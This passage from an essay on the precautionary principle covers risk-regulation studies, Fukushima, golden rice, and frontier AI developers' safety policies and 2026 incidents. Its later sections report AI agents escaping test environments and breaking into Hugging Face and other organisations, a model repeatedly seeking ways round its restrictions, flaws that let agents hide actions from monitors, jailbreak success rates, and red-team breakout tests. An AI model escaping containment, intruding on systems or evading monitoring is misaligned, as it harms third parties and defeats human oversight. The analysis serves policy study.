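Many people believe that Europe is more cautious about technology than the United States. Earlier writers had tested this by choosing a few famous disputes that suited them, such as hormones in beef. In 2005 James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener, Brendon Swedlow and two colleagues published a better test in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and judged for each year from 1970 to 2004 whether Europe or the United States regulated that risk more strictly.

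Averaged over the sampled risks, Europe and the United States did not differ significantly in strictness. There was some sign that Europe became modestly stricter by comparison after about 1990, but for most risks their relative strictness didn't change. This counts against the idea that a society adopts or rejects precaution for all risks alike. Europe has been stricter about genetically modified crops and the United States about fine particles in the air, which fits Sunstein's point that people who feel cautious are usually noticing some dangers and overlooking others.

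Random sampling removes most of the selection problem that affects *Late lessons* and its critics. The main weakness is that the study compares how strict the rules were, not whether they turned out to be right. It also counts a trivial hazard as much as a serious one. Comparing places with different rules made Kelsey's decision on thalidomide look wise afterwards. Someone could follow the same 100 risks to see which side suffered more, though that would take much longer than coding the rules.

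### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's other reactors gradually stopped operating. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose more in some regions than in others. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used those differences to estimate the effects of the higher prices. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The paper estimates that the higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held a little over a quarter of Japan's population.

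Neidell and colleagues went on to claim that closing the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. Their research brief on the study for the Cato Institute put the accident's toll at 1,362 deaths, including 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The study's estimate for the cities is slightly lower, so for those four years the claim depends on assuming that the rest of Japan responded to prices in the same way. Scaling the city estimate up to Japan's whole population gives roughly 4,600 deaths. The true figure might be lower if people in small towns rely more on kerosene heaters, or higher because the study counts only the effect of prices, not the air pollution from burning more fuel.

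The comparison also has a more basic fault, because closing the other reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The benefit was a lower chance of another accident, so judging the decision means comparing the deaths from cold with the deaths a second accident might have caused, multiplied by its probability. That number is hard to estimate, which is why the decision was difficult. The evacuation was itself a precaution against radiation, so if it was larger or longer than it needed to be, some of the 1,232 evacuation deaths should be counted with the deaths from cold, as harm caused by caution.

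The published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi 2021), is more restrained. It drops the precautionary principle from the title and the comparison with the accident from the abstract, but keeps the finding that higher electricity prices raised mortality in cold weather. That finding is valuable even without the comparison. Restricting one source of energy killed people by making heating more expensive, and nobody would have noticed those deaths without a statistical study, because death certificates don't list electricity prices as a cause.

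### The cost of delaying golden rice

Golden rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that lack of the vitamin blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype in 1999, and some expected farmers to have the rice by 2002. By 2014, no country had approved it for growing.

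Wesseler and Zilberman took their health figures from the pessimistic scenario in earlier research on India. In that scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 years of healthy life a year, or about 9% of the roughly 2.3 million that India loses annually to vitamin A deficiency. With discounting at 3% a year, a ten-year delay from 2002 would mean losing around 1.4 million years of healthy life. That total includes years spent blind or ill as well as years lost to early death.

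They then asked how serious the Indian government's fears about the rice would have to be to make the delay rational. This is the option-value argument of Arrow and Fisher turned round. If N is the net benefit of the rice apart from the feared harm, μ the discount rate, h the yearly chance that the doubts are resolved, and q the probability that the fears prove groundless, waiting makes sense only if the feared harm is at least

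N × (μ + (1 − q)h)/(μ + h).

The threshold is $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year for ten years, when N is about $2.76 billion, μ is about 3%, h is 10% and q is 50%. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this threshold as a measure of the opposition's economic power.

The $199 million is how large the feared harm would have to be to justify the government's delay, not a measured loss. It also depends heavily on q, the probability that research will clear the rice, which Wesseler and Zilberman assume. If the government is 90% sure that research will clear the rice, the threshold falls to about $0.84 billion, because a government that expects good news gains more by waiting for it. If it is only 10% sure, the threshold is about $2.55 billion. The model also counts all of the feared harm against an early launch, even though there is an even chance that the fear is groundless. Counting half of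 the harm would double the threshold to $3.4 billion.

The estimate of lost health depends on the starting date, though not on q. Critics pointed out that the rice was not ready in 2002. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they had relied on the expectations of experienced breeders and that regulation had caused the delay. Regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, so breeders had to cross a single approved version into local varieties, which was slower than developing many versions at once. This is a fair point about the rules, but it doesn't show that the rice would have been ready by 2002 without them, because breeders were still raising its beta-carotene content after the first prototype. The calculation also puts too much of the loss into the first ten years, because it spreads the benefits evenly over time, whereas farmers would have taken up the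 seed gradually.

Critics also said that other remedies, such as vitamin capsules and better diets, made the rice unnecessary. Wesseler and Zilberman answered that those remedies had existed for years and the deficiency was still common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. They cited an estimate that the rice would cost India between $3 and $19 for each year of healthy life saved, which is very cheap for a health programme. On balance the delay probably did serious harm, though the figure of 1.4 million is closer to what the rice would have saved in India if everything had gone to plan than to what India lost because of regulation.

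Golden rice's legal position is still unsettled in the Philippines, the country that came closest to growing it. The Philippines approved the crop for commercial growing in July 2021. In April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked that permit and the one for a pest-resistant eggplant, in a case brought by Greenpeace and other opponents. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* quotes the court's reasoning that "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties" gave rise to potentially grave threats. Growing could resume only when government agencies submitted proof of safety.

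The ruling applied a strong precautionary principle. The court treated disagreement among scientists as a reason for restriction and put the burden of proof on the rice's supporters, although regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged it safe to eat. The paralysis objection applies to this kind of ruling, since children who lack vitamin A face a well-established danger of blindness and death.

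The government's rice institute, PhilRice, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the US Department of Agriculture reported in December 2025 that the court was still reviewing the case. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that Philippine regulators approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial growing in April 2026. Two months later, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, a network of farmers and scientists called for the government to suspend that rice too. The network argued that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which a new crop will not fix.

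## Precaution in the written rules for frontier AI

The Philippine court could stop golden rice because farmers need a government permit to grow a modified crop. No American or European regulator has to approve a frontier AI system before a company trains it, so the most detailed precautionary rules for AI are the ones developers have written for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with first proposing such policies, so METR knows the subject well but isn't neutral about whether the policies are worth having.

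Most of the twelve companies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stated safeguards.

### How a capability threshold works

The details vary, but the usual procedure has five steps.

1. **Describe the harm.** The developer works out how an AI system could contribute to a disaster, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.
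2. **Set the threshold.** The developer chooses the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
3. **Test the system.** Researchers try to draw out everything it can do, since a dangerous user would try too.
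4. **Judge the result.** The developer decides whether the system has reached the threshold, is safely below it, or is too close for anyone to rule it out.
5. **Respond.** If the system has reached the threshold, or might have, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, it holds the system back.

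This is precaution in the ordinary sense, because nobody has to wait for an attack. How much precaution it involves depends mostly on the fourth step. As with the precautions at Asilomar, if missing a danger would do 1,000 times as much harm as the safeguards would, a chance of about 0.1% that the system has crossed the threshold is enough to justify them. Testers can rarely show that the chance is lower than that, so "we cannot rule it out" is a reasonable trigger for safeguards. OpenAI used those words about an unreleased model's hacking ability in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

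Tests can also miss abilities. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the system make several attempts and keeping the best one. In 2024 the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This moved the burden of proof towards those who wanted to release the model.

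That burden becomes harder to meet as systems improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. If developers can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, a rule with this trigger applies to every new model, and what the rule requires matters more than when it applies.

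### The three frameworks compared

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A system with "High" ability could make existing routes to severe harm easier. It needs adequate safeguards before release, but OpenAI can continue training it in the meantime. A system with "Critical" ability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too.

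OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the harms the company tracks. They must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Most of these criteria resemble conditions that philosophers have proposed. Plausibility is close to Gardiner's requirement that the bad outcome be realistic, and the last criterion is close to Sunstein's irreversible-harm principle. Measurability is an exception that makes sense for an engineering procedure, since nobody can apply a threshold without a test. But a harm that nobody knows how to measure may be just as serious, and under the Rio Declaration that kind of ignorance does not justify inaction.

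Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. METR's comparison still quotes Anthropic's text from before 2026, so its account of Google DeepMind's framework may also be out of date.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | The text METR compares |
| Harm | Catastrophes such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm from misuse or from systems that escape control |
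| Knowledge | Anthropic judges that a threshold has been crossed; for sabotage by AI, it is enough that serious sabotage is plausible | Tests and expert judgment point to High or Critical ability | Tests suggest that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level |
| Remedy | Planned safeguards and a public risk report; a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before release (High) and during development (Critical) | An adequate safety case before general release |
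| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Google's corporate governance bodies |
| Who can override | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the argument rests heavily on competitors' risks | The board, which has a safety committee | The same governance bodies |

(The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of Anthropic shares that lets it elect directors, but its members have no financial interest in the company.)

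All three companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds, and no outsider can stop a release. Each has also kept the option of responding to less careful rivals. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

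*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the 2025 version is clearer than the previous one, but that its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because the framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which one reader might take to mean a chance of one in a hundred and another one in a million. Manson raised the same objection to the word "catastrophe" in Steel's principle.

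In August 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. This is a large overhead for a precaution, but not building the system would mean giving up far more.

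### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy came closer to strong precaution than anything else in the industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The rule was still conditional in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, which allowed the company to deploy or store a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the stronger safeguards were in place.

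Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the safeguards Anthropic expects to achieve whatever other companies do from more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry. The old policy had combined the two. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" when referring to the industry-wide measures. For a model that can automate AI research, for example, it recommends that the developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log and monitor all critical development work.

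Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that it couldn't specify years in advance which tests and safeguards a future model would need. It said the old lists of controls were too rigid and that it preferred to specify what a developer must be able to argue.

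The second reason is easier to accept than the first. Rules can replace a list of controls with a requirement for a strong argument and still keep the commitment to stop when the argument fails.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, objected that the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". His objection was part of a list of complaints about Anthropic that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including its support for California's AI law and its strict filtering of biological questions. Those decisions are some evidence of good faith, but they don't replace a commitment to slow or stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be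 built safely, but this leaves the judgment to Anthropic.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that kind of argument. It must then delay until it can do the same.

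Both duties apply only when Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack. A strong precautionary principle treats uncertainty as a reason to hold back, but here uncertainty about competitors releases the company from its duty to do so. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other cases, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but the policy does not require it to.

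How much was lost depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the original promise. Its board could have amended the policy at any time, and keeping the promise had never required the company to give up much. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and a company that withdraws the promise before that point gives outsiders less reason to rely on its next one.

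In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is a cost-benefit analysis done by the developer itself. Anthropic also commits to admitting when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that other companies already create. Arguments based on marginal risk need scrutiny because many small risks can leave the world less safe, as Hansson found many cautious choices can. If five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully call its own share small compared with that of the other four, but together they have added about five points.

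### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automating AI research several times. In the current version, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A model also meets it through "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

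Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding standard than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years' progress happens in one, and effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of self-reinforcing improvement. A suspicious reader might think the company was changing the threshold because it was getting close to it.

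The revision didn't keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the overall trend.

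In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside reviewers had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, though they agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. On the ninefold baseline, that would be about 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small to measure reliably. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

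Precaution here requires acting on a forecast. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a developer that waited for proof of acceleration would apply its safeguards late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic hasn't published which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it redacted forecasts from what METR could disclose.

Meeting the threshold doesn't stop development. Anthropic's plans at this point include ambitious security research, monitoring of all its critical development work, and systematic checks on how its models behave. It also planned to become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the outsiders paid to do so through its bug bounties. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this for its biological weapons filters on 6 October. A more binding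 requirement applies to risk reports on models that cross the threshold. If the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must have an independent reviewer examine the full version. The reviewer can publish objections but can't block anything.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Under a capability threshold, the developer may go ahead until tests give some sign of danger. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer from the start. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" for a particular deployment. Engineers have long used such arguments for nuclear plants and aircraft.

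A developer might claim that an AI system can't help amateurs make a biological weapon. The safety case would break the claim into parts, perhaps that the system lacks certain knowledge, that filters block the dangerous requests it could answer, and that nobody can steal the unfiltered version. Each part needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can attack the weakest one. If the filters fail, the developer has to repair the argument or withdraw the claim, even if the reviewer hasn't proved that anyone would build a weapon.

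On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed extending this to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. This matters because an AI system with access to tools can do damage during training, before any decision about release.

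The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical guidelines under which developers would avoid rewarding systems for cheating, isolate them from the internet and other networks, and keep tamper-proof records of their actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and each would have a veto, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The reviewers would include a head of research, a head of safety and the chief scientist. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

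Giving each reviewer a separate veto is itself a precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound case. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices the flaw is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and the chance that at least one rejects a sound case is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The company accepts more false alarms to miss fewer flaws. But managers who share a deadline and an employer may make the same mistakes, in which case three vetoes offer little more protection than one.

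OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. New abilities can appear at each level of training, so evidence about the last system may not apply to the next. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

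This moves the burden of proof from the company's safety staff to the people who want to train the model. The Wingspread participants wanted the burden to move from the public to the company, but this doesn't do that, because the company also judges whether the argument is good enough. A drug company, by contrast, has to convince a regulator, and Frances Kelsey could refuse thalidomide because she didn't work for its manufacturer.

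### The European and Californian rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The harms it covers include actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread widely. This range of harms is broader than in any of the company frameworks. Developers must evaluate such models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

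A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how companies can comply. Signatories recognise the precautionary principle by name, particularly where poor data prevents a complete assessment of a risk. They agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and to report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. According to CIO Dive, the code makes developers responsible for reducing harm and requires technical documents that EU officials can review.

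The European rules come close to requiring a safety case for development as well as sale. But the developer sets the standard of acceptable risk, decides whether its model meets it, and can begin training without anyone's approval. The European Commission can demand information, impose fines and order a model off the market, but it uses these powers mainly after the developer has decided. Under EU rules for medicines and pesticides, a company can't sell a product until officials approve it.

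California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is milder. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's framework uses a threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so the law covers much smaller disasters, but it mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. TensorFeed, a technology site, lists the other main duties. Before deploying a model, a developer must publish its intended uses and a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessment, including the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office and must not punish employees who raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company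 that spends billions on computing.

Neither law requires proof of safety before development. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework violates the law, so a company that promises less has fewer ways to violate it. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, which covers released models, and internal ones in some cases where a system might get around human oversight. A gap in the rules for internal use is serious because that is where automated AI research would happen.

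### Waiting periods and limits on capability

At the end of November 2026, both companies put forward a different kind of rule. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

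A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone has found a sign of danger, so a developer can't avoid it by interpreting its tests generously. In that respect it is stricter than a threshold. But as in the models of option value, a two-week wait is useful only if people study the AI model during that time and are willing to extend the wait if they find something wrong.

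OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

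Such a limit treats general ability as a warning sign, so nobody has to identify a particular weapon or crime in advance. This answers the objection that thresholds cover only harms someone has already imagined and learned to measure. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure, perplexity, is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

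## What frontier AI developers did when risks appeared

Companies that set their own thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them may still behave carefully, so their conduct is worth examining separately from their rules. Precaution differs from reaction, which comes after an incident. A reaction can be fast and thorough, but only precaution shows whether a developer will give something up to avoid a harm that may never happen.

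### Safeguards against unproven dangers

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the main worry was that the model might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun work on the stronger safeguards in its policy when its newest model didn't require them, and it applied them to Claude Opus 4 although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

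The safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests in real time, slower and more powerful filters to catch attempts to get round them, and better protection against theft of the model. Customers could still buy access to the model, and Anthropic exempted some users from the filters. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of loosening its promises just as the model came out.

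OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was treating it as having High ability as a precaution. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) describes the safeguards in place at release, which included refusing suspicious requests and sending potentially unsafe ones to experts for review. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same reasoning, in nearly the same words, for the company's next major model.

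In February 2026 OpenAI extended the approach to hacking when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as its first with High ability in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. To guard against misuse, OpenAI combines model refusals, filters, and later detection of abuse, and it says it has strengthened these defences with each launch since.

Both companies acted without proof of harm, and in the two biological cases they said so plainly. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the classification of ChatGPT agent as a significant step. But each precaution left the product on sale, so these decisions don't show what the companies would do if caution meant giving up a product. The precautions are also hard to check. The review *ChatGPT Agent* says OpenAI's security standard was so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically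 unfalsifiable from the outside".

As with Jonas's prophecies of doom, the absence of an attack won't settle whether the filters were needed.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with software tools. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

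OpenAI's decision on Astra is the clearest example of precaution at either company. Nobody had reported harm from the model, but OpenAI restricted its own researchers as well as its customers because of an ability Astra might turn out to have. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* cites a description of the decision as possibly the first time a frontier developer had slowed one of its own models over hacking risk.

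The uncertainty lasted less than four weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, experts had found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI now believed the model met the Critical threshold. The ability was no longer in doubt, so the later safeguards were closer to prevention than to precaution, though it was still uncertain whether anyone would misuse the model or it would act without permission.

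OpenAI released Astra anyway. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, planned to give more defenders access later, and gave everyone else a version with stronger safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's filters might catch what the model failed to refuse, so the true figure could be much lower.

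Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its safeguards might mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Such false alarms are much less serious than delaying a medicine, because a user can appeal against an interruption or start again.

### The pauses that followed incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they broke into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that other developers soon disclosed. On 30 July Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 test runs showed Claude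 had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model in August, and in September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training.

| When | Developer | Trigger | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 2026 | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
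| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions by its models, disclosed in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

OpenAI's first response was narrower and faster than the two-week pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume under new requirements for isolation and monitoring. For the largest run, it also wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as their developers intend.

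Smaller training runs and tests continued during the pause. Yicai, a Chinese business news site, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and thought the pause would affect only later ones.

Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI did. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to two incidents reported in late July, one involving Claude Mythos 5.

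OpenAI disputed that it was only reacting. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports its position that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models became more capable. That is fair for the restrictions on Astra, which had a separate cause, but the two-week pause came after the break-in. OpenAI also had other signs of trouble. In July it described a model, then in internal use, that often kept looking for ways around its restrictions when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

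Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, it already had a suitable precaution but had not applied it to its own research. It monitored the internal work it considered most dangerous, but not every training or test run in which a model could use tools. In 2025 both companies had concentrated on what customers might do with a released model. These incidents happened inside the developers' own operations and needed no malicious customer, so precautions taken at the point of release can't prevent accidents of this kind.

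### Whether the September pause has ended

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The incident that caused the pause occurred 23 days after the company restarted its largest run under the new security requirements, so those requirements failed to keep every model off the internet. The monitoring worked better, as OpenAI says an automatic monitor detected the incident, and the company stopped it from going further.

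Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some attempts succeeded, exposing flaws that the company had not known about. OpenAI fixed these flaws and restricted internet access further. It reported no route to the internet that agents could easily use undetected by its monitors. This was a better use of a pause than waiting, because the company looked for evidence that its defences were inadequate. The models of option value support this approach, although 11 days is a short time to look.

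The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports one of the few outside checks. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

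In November OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that a model must get permission from this system before producing each response, and that the company can halt a task within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. If the control system fails, the models it covers stop until it recovers. At first this default applied only to frontier research, and the company planned to extend it to the rest. The default is precautionary in a strict sense, because models halt when it is uncertain whether they are under control, without anyone having to show that something has gone wrong. Thirty-five seconds is still a long time for software that can take many actions a second, and OpenAI says it wants to reduce the delay to zero.

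### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

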